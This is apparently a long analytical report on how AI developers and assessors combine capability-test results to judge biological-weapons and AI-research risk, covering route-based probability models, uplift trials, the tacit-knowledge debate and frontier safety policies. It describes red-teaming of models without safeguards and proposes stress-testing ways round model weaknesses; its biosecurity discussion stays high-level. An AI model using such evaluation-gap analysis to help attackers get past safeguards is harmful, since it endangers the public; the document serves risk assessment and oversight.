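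The threshold of 0.25 is inside that range, so the assessors can't rule the threat out, and they can rule it in only by assuming something about dependence. If the five figures were conditional probabilities, which Murray and colleagues ask experts for, the probabilities of the two routes would be exactly 0.054 and 0.35. The total would then be between 0.35 and 0.35 + 0.054 = 0.404, which is above the threshold however the routes are related.

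### Finding the step that matters most

*Birnbaum importance* measures how much the total changes per unit change in one step. It is named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, who proposed it in 1969. The easiest way to calculate it, which *BDDs Strike Back* (2022) uses as the definition for fault trees, is to work out the total twice:

**importance of a step = total if the step is certain − total if the step is impossible**

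If B2 were certain, Route B would work with probability 0.7 and the total would be 1 − 0.946 × 0.3 = 0.716. If B2 were impossible, only Route A would be left, at 0.054. The difference is 0.66.

| Step | Chance | Total if impossible | Total if certain | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| B1 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
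| A1 | 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Rausand's lecture slides on reliability engineering, *Component Importance*, show that a step's importance is also the probability that the step decides the outcome. B2 decides the outcome when the attacker has succeeded at B1 and Route A has failed, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.946 = 0.66.

Within each route, the weakest step matters most. A3 is the weakest of all five steps but ranks only third in importance, because an attacker who fails at it can still try Route B. An assessor who retested the step with the lowest score would therefore have picked the wrong one.

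Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates, then spending most of the effort on good data for the steps with the highest importance. This saves work on steps such as A2. Nobody has tested A2, but the total stays between 0.35 and 0.41 whatever its true value is.

The ranking leaves out how uncertain each estimate is. Suppose the experts agree that B1 is between 0.65 and 0.75 but put A3 between 0.05 and 0.40. Moving B1 across its range changes the total by 0.47 × 0.10 = 0.05, while moving A3 across its range changes it by 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.12, so A3 would be the better one to test. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest looking for the estimate whose uncertainty most raises the upper end of the risk.

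The ranking also assumes independence. The assessors can check the ranking without that assumption by using the Fréchet limits. The highest possible total is A3 + B2, and the lowest is B1 + B2 − 1. B2 is the only step that affects both limits, so it is still the one to retest.

### A retest that changes the verdict

Suppose the testers find that the model had seen several of the 12 tasks for B2 during training. They write a larger set of new tasks, and the estimate for B2 falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Route B then works with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and the total is 1 − 0.946 × 0.93 = 0.12. A quicker way to get the same answer is to multiply the fall of 0.4 by B2's importance, 0.66, and subtract the result from the old total, which gives 0.385 − 0.4 × 0.66 = 0.12.

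Each route now has a chance of at most 0.1, so the total is at most 0.2. That is below the threshold whatever the dependence, so the assessors can rule the threat out. Retesting A3 could not have done this, because even with a score of 0, the total could still have been as high as 0.35. The average of the five scores is still 0.48.

The retest has to be longer than the original test. If the testers had used only 12 new tasks and the model had solved one, a true rate for B2 as high as 0.34 would still be plausible, which would put the total at 0.28. The testers also have to accept the new result if it raises the total. An estimate of 0.8 for B2 would have raised it to 0.58.

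### A new model opens the other route

Now put B2 back to its original 0.5, and suppose that a new model raises A3 from 0.1 to 0.6. Route A works with probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.324, six times as high as before, and the total rises from 0.385 to 1 − 0.676 × 0.65 = 0.56. (It is a coincidence that this equals the average of the original scores. The average of the new ones is 0.66.)

With the retested figure for B2, the new model would raise the total from 0.12 to 0.37. A threat that the assessors had correctly ruled out would be back above the threshold, although the attacker had learned nothing new.

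The new model also changes which steps matter. The importance of A2 rises from 0.06 to 0.35 because nearly everyone no longer fails the step after it. A2 wasn't worth testing before, but with B2 at 0.5, the total could now be from 0.35 to 0.70 depending on A2. The assessors therefore need to recalculate the ranking of the steps as well as the total.

A conclusion that depends on a bottleneck is valid only while the bottleneck lasts, so it needs an expiry date and a trigger for earlier review. After the retest, the highest possible total is A3 + B2 = 0.2, so the trigger is a rise in that sum above the threshold of 0.25. A separate limit of 0.15 for each step would miss a model that scored 0.14 on both, even though the sum would be 0.28. The trigger is cautious, since those two scores would give a total of only 0.17 if the steps were independent.

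The European Union has a similar requirement in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces. Companies that sign the code must report why they consider a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs or if the model changes materially, for example through further training, new tools or a larger computing budget. A company that makes the change itself must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model.

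The code also requires an update at least every six months for a company's most capable models, but the company can skip it if the model hasn't changed. That exception is risky when the conclusion depends on a bottleneck. If a criminal group started selling help with A3, the total would rise as it would with a better model. The company would still have to update its report if it had reason to think its assessment was wrong, but it might not notice without a scheduled review.

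### A model statement of findings

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard for reporting chemical and biological capability tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It asks developers to connect their conclusion to specific results, and to say which results would have changed it and whether they told anyone so in advance. Developers should also predict how performance may improve over the next three to six months and report notable disagreements. The standard covers how clearly developers report their tests, not the quality of the tests or conclusions, and its checklist has no items on substitutes or dependence between steps.

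This statement for the invented threat, after the retest of B2, includes both:

On 1 December 2026, the assessors concluded that one trained attacker using Model X has about a 12% chance of causing the harm, below the 25% at which the company has agreed to add safeguards. If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. The attacker must complete all three steps of Route A or both steps of Route B, so the assessors multiplied the chances within each route and then calculated the chance that at least one route works. The limiting steps are A3 and B2, each at 0.1, and the assessors found no services that could replace the model at either step. Nobody has tested A2, but the total would stay between 7% and 15% whatever its true value. The first test of B2 gave 0.5, which would have made the total 39%, but the assessors discarded that result because the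 model had seen some of the tasks in training. One assessor thinks the replacement tasks are harder than a real attack and would put B2 at 0.3, which would bring the total just above 25%. The assessors expect the next model to do better at A3, possibly well enough to reverse this conclusion. The conclusion expires on 1 June 2027, and the assessors will review it sooner if the estimates for A3 and B2 add up to more than 0.25, if someone begins selling a substitute for either step, or if anyone finds a third route. They will also review it before the company releases a version with further training, new tools or a larger computing budget.

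The sentence with the dissenting estimate is the most useful one for an official because it shows that a plausible change to one number would reverse the verdict.

A clearly stated rule can still be unsuitable. In a sample text by McCaslin and colleagues, a fictional developer raises its risk level if at least three of five conditions hold, such as beating human experts on two benchmarks or giving novices a large uplift. Counting would not work for the five steps here because they aren't interchangeable. Four of them originally scored 0.5 or more, and three still do after the retest, so a three-of-five rule would be triggered both times, even though the total fell from 0.385 to 0.12.

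### A checklist for a reviewer

| Subject | Question to ask | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does each route need every step listed, and has an outsider looked for other routes? | A list of abilities with no indication of which ones go together |
| Substitutes | What could the attacker use instead of the model at each limiting step? | Scores for the model alone |
| Untested steps | What range did the assessors use for each one? | A blank that counts as zero |
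| Rule and reason | How did the assessors combine steps, how did they combine routes, and do the numbers suit those operations? | An average across steps, or test scores multiplied as if they were probabilities |
| Dependence | How far could the total move if steps succeed or fail together? | A single figure with no range |
| Test quality | Would the tests of the limiting steps have revealed the ability? | A short test, a small budget or refusals behind the lowest score |
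| Sensitivity | Which step moves the total most, and how good is the evidence for it? | Most of the testing went into steps that hardly matter |
| What would change the conclusion | Which result would reverse it, and when does it expire? | Conditions that the assessors wrote after seeing the results |

A reviewer with little time should check the structure first. If the assessors had overlooked a third, independent route with a 0.4 chance of working, the true total would be 1 − 0.946 × 0.93 × 0.6 = 0.47 instead of 0.12, and retesting the five known steps would not have revealed the missing route.

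## Whether hard physical steps still limit biological weapons risk

The best-known argument that AI adds little to the risk of biological weapons is that an attack requires both information and physical work, and language models mainly supply information. If laboratory work and delivery stay hard, better models make little difference. The logic is sound, because a low chance of success at a step that every route needs limits the whole threat. But most capability tests don't measure whether the physical steps are still that hard.

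### Five stages on paper

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an early attempt to test each stage of the process: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 had a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

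Each participant completed five written tasks, one per stage, in a single session of up to five hours. Graders who didn't know which participants had used GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 10. On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than experts without it. Students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 higher on accuracy and 0.41 higher on completeness. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could have detected only very large effects.

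Within each task, the scoring treated steps as a chain, so participants who missed an early step got no points for later steps that depended on it. But the headline figures average all five stages, so they can't show whether GPT-4 helped at the stage that would have stopped an attacker. The five scores also don't describe a single route, because each task covered a different biological agent to limit what participants could learn. Nobody did any laboratory work, and OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a threat.

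Later studies found much larger effects on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts with only the internet on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. Anthropic's results show the same contrast between written and hands-on tasks. A 2024 experiment with basic biology procedures found no evidence that Claude helped, while people in a later planning exercise scored higher and made fewer serious errors with Claude (Último Segundo, *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA*, 2026).

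AI can help with the second, physical half of the process as well as the first. Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, similarly separates a planning phase from a physical one, but she cautions that real projects backtrack, repeat steps and change their order. Someone whose experiment fails goes back to looking for information, so a model that can explain the failure improves the chance of success at a physical step, even though it supplies only text.

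### Six stages, two of them with several routes

Anterola and colleagues adapted OpenAI's list into a chain of six stages and multiplied the chances of success. Each chance assumes that the attacker has completed the earlier stages, and each is specific to one type of attacker, so the product already allows for skilled people doing well at several stages. This table gives their view of the main barrier at each stage and of the tests available in July 2026:

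| Stage | Main barrier | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | Information | Saturated: the strongest models are at or near the top of the scale |
| Acquisition | Physical access and suppliers' screening | One set, from OpenAI, with an unpublished method |
| Enhancement | Hands-on knowledge | Virology questions on which the best models scored about 52% and experts 22% |
| Formulation | Hands-on knowledge | One troubleshooting test that covers part of the stage |
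| Delivery | Physical and operational | None |
| Evasion | Institutions | None listed |

Models have improved since then, with Mythos 5.1 reaching 58% on similar virology questions. Tests are also moving closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 that require a model to interpret raw results from routine experiments. But the best tests still cover areas where models are strong, while the weakest-link argument for reassurance depends on acquisition, formulation and delivery, where tests are poor or missing. Anterola and colleagues admit that, for delivery, the reassurance rests on an assumption about the structure of the threat and not on a measurement.

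Anthropic's uplift trials, in which people write a plan with or without the model, come closest to testing the whole chain. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the 2.0 that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Claude Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be noise. A good plan for delivery is also weak evidence that anyone could carry it out.

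Anterola and colleagues argue that an attacker has several ways to carry out acquisition and delivery, so it is wrong to treat each as a single obstacle, as simply multiplying six numbers does. They use the "at least one" formula for those two stages and multiply the results by the numbers for the other four.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker can complete each of these two stages in three ways, each with a 0.2 chance of success. A simple product counts only one way per stage, so the chance of completing both stages is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the attacker can try all three ways and they succeed or fail independently, the chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488 for each stage and about 0.24 for both, roughly six times as high. If the three ways succeed or fail together because they need the same skill, the extra ways add nothing and the figure stays at 0.04. The simple product is therefore the lowest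 plausible answer.

The same arithmetic applies to safeguards. The US has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* headline in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. In the invented example, completely closing one of the three ways to acquire materials would lower the figure for that stage from 0.488 to 0.36. An assessor who had drawn acquisition as a single step would expect a much larger reduction.

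Two features of the six-stage chain could make the risk look too low. An attacker who uses a known agent may not need the enhancement stage, and multiplying by the probability of an unnecessary stage can only lower the estimate. Suppliers' screening also appears twice, as a barrier to acquisition and again under evasion. If an expert allows for it both times, the same obstacle lowers the estimate twice.

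The weakest-link argument is also less reassuring about changes in risk than about its level. Suppose ideation has a 0.3 chance of success and all the later stages together have a 0.001 chance. If AI raises the chance for ideation to 0.9, the overall chance rises from 0.0003 to 0.0009. It is still tiny but has tripled, as has the expected harm if the number of attempts stays the same. Any further rise would have to come almost entirely from the later stages, because ideation is already close to 1.

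Anterola and colleagues think the physical barriers still hold but are eroding. They cite an AI system that designed 92 antibody-like proteins that worked in laboratory tests, and another that connects AI to smart glasses and robots to help with experiments as they happen. They treat the weakest-link argument as a time-limited assumption that needs monitoring. They would trigger stronger safeguards when estimated uplift passes a preset level such as 2.0 and is concentrated in acquisition, formulation and delivery. Nobody can apply that trigger yet, because nobody has published the stage-by-stage estimates it requires.

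### The dispute over tacit knowledge

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that is hard to write down or teach, such as manual skill or a sense of why an experiment is going wrong. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) is the usual reference for the view that a lack of this know-how, and of an organisation able to sustain it, limits weapons programmes more than a lack of information does. If so, a chatbot offers more information to attackers who mainly lack know-how and organisation.

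The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the standard example. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. Despite this spending, its repeated attempts to make biological agents failed, in at least one case probably because of contamination, and its attempts to spray them also failed. The programme failed at two or more necessary steps, so solving only one of these problems would not have been enough.

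But the cult then gave up on biology and made the nerve agent sarin. The hard steps prevented a biological attack but not mass murder, so an assessor's conclusion depends on which of the two is defined as the harm. The case is also about three decades old. Righetti notes that much of the evidence for tacit knowledge comes from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory methods have become simpler since. Some experts he interviewed thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle to recreate a known pathogen outside their speciality, while others thought that most novices could do it with online resources.

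Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the premise that tacit knowledge is a barrier. According to Anterola and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey report that current models can guide a user through recovering a live virus. But a novice may still fail with good guidance, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that none of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) make a more careful case against the tacit knowledge barrier. They sort the skills grouped under “tacit knowledge” by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest forms of misuse don't require it. They note that thousands of school and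 university students enter a competition to engineer organisms every year.

Those students usually have teachers and teammates. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, novices who worked alone for eight weeks mostly failed, with or without AI, which suggests that "weeks without supervision" is optimistic for a whole sequence of tasks. But the trial doesn't show that poor manual skill caused these failures, and a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND indicates that it often didn't.

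Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the AI group's notebooks and conversations for one task, molecular cloning. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Only 29 participants made a final attempt that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original analysis made hands-on skill look like the bottleneck because it counted 56 of the 77 participants as having requested the correct materials, which put the success rate at 21%. Many of those 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones.

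The 41% success rate may overstate how well novices would do in general, because people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways too. Even among them, 17 of the 29 failed. But a large share of the failures came earlier, at a step where the models often gave wrong advice. Information was the limit at that step, and AI was supposed to be good at providing it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions.

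Sceptics' second argument is about equipment. Ho and Berg (2025) report in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that some virologists stress that suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to set up without attracting attention. Written tests barely cover this obstacle, and the trial provided its participants with a laboratory. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to one. The need for equipment therefore stops attackers who lack access, but not those who have it. A single "infrastructure" figure for all attackers would hide the group that matters most, people who have the access but not the skill.

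Ho and Berg also note that a poor score on the written tests would be good evidence of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous. Models now do well on most of these tests, so the results provide much less reassurance than they once did.

### Righetti's estimate of the yearly risk

Righetti models one narrow threat: an individual or a group of up to five, not directed by a state or terrorist organisation, that starts an epidemic killing more than 10,000 people. He multiplies six quantities:

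**expected deaths per year = people with the means × laboratory success × operational success × share who try × chance that it spreads × deaths if it does**

"Operational success" means overcoming the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection. Righetti first gave it a lower probability, but his reviewers pointed out that people who succeed in the laboratory are unusually capable or determined. He then raised the estimate to make it conditional on laboratory success.

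In his main scenario, an AI system crosses two thresholds. In a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can produce an influenza virus within three months. In another trial, graduates using AI write attack plans that a panel of national security experts scores at 7 out of 9 on average. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in a 2023 study.

Righetti estimates that crossing both thresholds without new safeguards would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model. Their median estimates were lower, with the yearly chance rising from 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read a draft of his reasoning first,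 so their broad agreement isn't independent confirmation. The intervals before and after overlap a great deal, although much of that uncertainty affects both figures equally.

Here are his central figures for three groups of people. Arrows show changes from the present to the AI scenario, and the last row multiplies the figures above it by a 20% chance that a released virus causes an epidemic.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Others |
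|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Operational success | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who try each year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

(Righetti's tables label the operational row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation treats it as a success rate. His summary gives 33% in place of 26%.)

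The last row adds up to 0.16% today and 1.14% with AI, close to the results of his simulations. About three quarters of the risk now comes from the smallest group, the biologists. In the AI scenario, graduates account for 60% of it, because there are so many of them.

Only part of the increase in the table comes from things a capability test could measure. If only the graduates' laboratory success changed, from 1% to 11%, the total would rise to 0.47%, which is about a third of the full increase. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups, and that graduates and others would be twice as likely to try if success looked easier. Without the second assumption, the total would be 0.69%. That assumption is a reasonable guess about human behaviour, but no test of a model can confirm it.

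Operational success doesn't change, even though the second threshold is about operations. Righetti explains that two effects roughly cancel. AI would help people plan, but it would also get many more ordinary people through the laboratory stage, and they would be worse at operations than the exceptional few who get through now. If AI crossed only the laboratory threshold, operational success should therefore fall. Halving it for graduates and others would lower the total to 0.69%, still more than four times the present figure. Help at one stage is worth more when the next stage is easier, but in this model some people can already get through each stage.

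Righetti differs from those who rely on the physical bottleneck mainly over whether a single hard step blocks all attempts. Many of the experts he interviewed said that none does, and described several imperfect barriers that each stop some people. On that view, the effects of improvements multiply. In his simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share who try rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year.

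### How close the laboratory trial came to the threshold

The trial by Hong and colleagues comes closest to testing Righetti's first threshold. Based on the numbers who completed all three core tasks, a standard 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the AI group. Taken at face value, the trial rules out a benefit from AI as large as 10 points.

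That conclusion applies only to the conditions of the trial. Its participants were mostly undergraduates, not graduates, and they did separate tasks with a harmless virus instead of one continuous procedure with influenza. They had 156 hours in the laboratory, about four weeks of full-time work, while Righetti's threshold allows three months. The extra time could matter a lot. In a survey that Righetti used, the median respondent put a science graduate's chance of success without AI at 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. But he estimates that only 32% of those who put in a month would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. AI that shortened the learning period would therefore help many people who now give up.

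The trial also makes it harder to judge Righetti's starting estimate. He assumes that 1% of graduates could already succeed in the laboratory, yet 6.6% of the internet group completed the core tasks. The tasks may have been easier than the work a real weapon would require. If they weren't, the present risk is higher than he assumes, and a 10-percentage-point improvement would increase it by a smaller factor.

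The trial's biggest limitation is that its models date from mid-2025. It supports the claim that laboratory work held novices back even with the AI of that time, but it can't show that this is still true. The participants' results suggest how much difference better advice might have made. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but ten of them missed full completion because they had failed at cloning, the task on which the models gave so much bad advice. If those ten had succeeded at cloning at the 41% rate that Rodriguez and colleagues calculated, the group would have had about eight completions instead of four, or 10%, which is 4 points above the internet group. If all ten had succeeded, the rate would have been 18%, nearly 12 points above the internet group and past Righetti's threshold, even with the same number of people producing the virus.

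## How AI developers combine their test results

Righetti set numerical thresholds before anyone ran a test. AI developers mostly define their thresholds in words, and their own staff decide whether the results cross them. Few developers state a rule for combining test results, but the wording of a threshold usually implies one, so two companies with differently worded thresholds could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores.

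### The rules implied by the policies

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy for severe risks. Here is what four of them ask:

| Policy | What crosses the threshold | Implied rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | The highest rating in any risk category sets the overall rating | Maximum |
| OpenAI, 2025 (cybersecurity) | The model has either of two abilities | OR |
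| Meta, 2025 | The model uniquely enables any one threat scenario, each needing several abilities | OR across scenarios, AND within each |
| Anthropic, 2026 (new biological or chemical weapons) | A well-funded team could go from design to release without a world-leading specialist | AND |
| Anthropic, 2026 (AI research) | The model could replace all research staff, or progress has doubled and automation is a plausible cause | OR, with an AND in the second branch |
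| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Misuse would add expected harm at severe scale | Sum of chance times harm |

OpenAI's 2023 rule suits separate threats, because being bad at biology doesn't make a model worse at hacking. The rule doesn't help with combining several hacking tests into one cybersecurity rating.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or finding and exploiting useful software flaws. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automates anything.

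Meta's word "uniquely" means that substitutes count. If two developers release models that enable the same attack, neither model enables it uniquely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing Anthropic's model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so a rival's newer model doesn't count as a substitute. The policy also assumes that the attackers already have millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes. The model only has to supply what such a team would lack.

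Google DeepMind (2025) used the expected-harm wording for a new threshold on harmful manipulation. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3% in a scenario with 50 attempts a year, and each success causes $200 million in harm. The added expected harm is 50 × 0.02 × $200 million = $200 million a year, even though each attempt still has a 97% chance of failing.

### A ratio just under two

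In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons, and released the model with stronger safeguards. Part of the evidence was a trial described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on the main steps of acquisition. The institute listed no such trial for any of six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

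To test for its next higher threshold, Anthropic ran the virology trials that gave ratios of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, against a warning level of 2. It concluded that Opus 4.5 was below the threshold, but the ratio alone could not have supported that conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that each group had nine people whose scores typically differed from their group's average by 40%. A measured ratio of 1.97 would be compatible with a true ratio anywhere from about 1.4 to 2.9, and the true ratio would be almost as likely to be above 2 as below it.

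A ratio also depends on how well people do without the model. If the internet group scores 25% and the Claude group 50%, the ratio is 2. The same 25-point gain over 40% gives a ratio of only 1.6. If the internet group scores more than 50%, no model can double its score. A warning level of 2 therefore gets harder to reach as public information improves, even if the model helps just as much.

Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 listed the trial as one of ten sets of biological results, alongside expert red-teaming and an exercise with the US government's CAISI. Using several kinds of evidence makes sense when one of them is as imprecise as this trial. But that made the warning level of 2 only a prompt for discussion, and someone still had to decide what the ten sets of results meant together.

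### How Anthropic ruled out new biological weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold for new weapons but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The evidence on Mythos 5.1 was mixed. The most worrying result came from a planning exercise on a crop disease, in which Anthropic compared two teams that included plant disease specialists with three teams of general microbiologists. Every team had the model and an AI specialist. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The threshold is about replacing scarce expertise, so the exercise came close to testing the right thing. But there were only five teams, the task was to protect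 a crop, and an ordinary plant disease specialist is not one of the few hundred people in the world the policy refers to.

The expert red-teamers were less impressed. Biologists who had tried both models rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0 out of 4. No expert has rated any Anthropic model as equal to a world-leading specialist. A group of Anthropic's science fellows also tried to design a new agent, and graders found their plans only marginally feasible.

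Anthropic based its verdict on the weaknesses that the red-teamers found. The high scores on the automated virology tests did not affect it, because those tests concern known weapons, and Anthropic already treated the model as able to help with such weapons.

This is weakest-link reasoning in which the weak links are general traits, such as poor judgement, rather than steps in making a weapon. Someone still has to show that attackers depend on the model in these areas and can't work around its weaknesses. The red-teaming gives some reason to doubt this, because Mythos 5.1 tended to offer over-optimistic plans but readily corrected them when users challenged it. An attacker who learned to challenge it might therefore do better than the ratings suggest. Anthropic also thought that some of the weaknesses might be worse in the version the experts used, which had no safeguards. The company is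 trying to fix the weaknesses, which would remove the bottleneck its verdict depends on.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that the decision rests mostly on red-teaming by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons. Those three chemists' scores ranged from 0 to about 3 on a four-point scale, so replacing one of them could have changed the overall impression. The review also criticises Anthropic for not asking any outside organisation to check the conclusion.

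The verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 relied on this one because the new model had much the same weaknesses. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same extra biological safeguards as its recent public models, which limits the damage if the verdict is wrong.

To test Mythos 5.2 in November, Anthropic set participants two problems, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. In the results, which Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of the 16 participants on one problem and 14 of the 16 on the other said that they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the work would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which is too low to satisfy an end-to-end threshold, and the model still overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

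Mowshowitz worries that somebody will find a way round the models' usual failures, and he doubts these tests would detect it in advance. Since those failures keep the models below the threshold, the most useful extra test would be to try directly to get round them, for example by giving participants a second model used only to criticise the first one's plans.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

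Sometimes a developer can avoid choosing an aggregation rule. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the AI research threshold because it scored lower on every automated test than Mythos 5, which the company had already judged to be below the threshold. If every score is lower, the minimum, maximum, product and average are all lower. The argument works whether the threat needs every step or only one route, provided the earlier verdict was right and the tests cover the abilities that matter.

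Comparing a new model with its predecessor stops working when the new model is better at some things and worse at others, or slightly better at most of them. The developer then has to judge whether the improvements are large enough to matter. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as modestly better than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 as modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Four successive improvements of 10% compound to 46%, even though none looks important alone. A developer could guard against this by comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment from scratch, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

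### Whether AI research has doubled in speed

Anthropic's most precise number is in its threshold for AI research. One way to cross that threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold improvement, a year at double speed brings an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

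For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.88 (95% confidence interval 1.62 to 2.28) and concluded that the model was below the threshold of 2. In the ninefold example, a speed-up of 1.88 means a 62-fold improvement in a year (interval 35-fold to 150-fold). Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic can't rule out 2 when the interval contains it, and noted that the estimate reached 2 or more in 32 of 100 repeated fits. If those fits give a rough probability of 0.32, the usual decision rule favours precautions whenever failing to recognise a crossed threshold would be more than about twice as bad as acting too early.

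The day after the release, in an update to the documents for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the threshold is about the company's progress. But someone who read only the system card would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had not met the policy's threshold.

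The other way to cross the threshold is for a model to replace all of Anthropic's researchers. METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate the company's research, but was not certain. Meeting either condition is enough to cross the threshold, so METR's judgment does not change the result once the company has met the other condition.

Outside testing is of limited help with such verdicts. METR (2026) had ten working days to test Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. It stated that it was gathering evidence about AI research ability, not verifying whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

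Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty. In February 2026, it wrote that ruling out an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It had therefore committed to publishing a sabotage risk report for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5, whatever the verdict on the threshold. If a precaution takes little enough effort to apply every time, a developer can take it without first deciding whether a model has crossed the threshold.

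### Inability arguments

The 2024 template by Goemans and colleagues is weakest-link reasoning in the form of a written safety case. At the top is the claim that the model's hacking ability poses no unacceptable risk. Below it, the developer lists the ways in which the model could cause harm, and for each one gives the tasks that an attacker would need it to do and the evidence that it fails them. The logic is the reverse of the threat tree:

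**the threat is out of reach if, on every route, at least one necessary step is out of reach**

An attacker needs to complete every step of just one route. To argue that an attacker can't succeed, the developer must therefore show that at least one step fails on every route, and the argument doesn't hold if they overlooked one.

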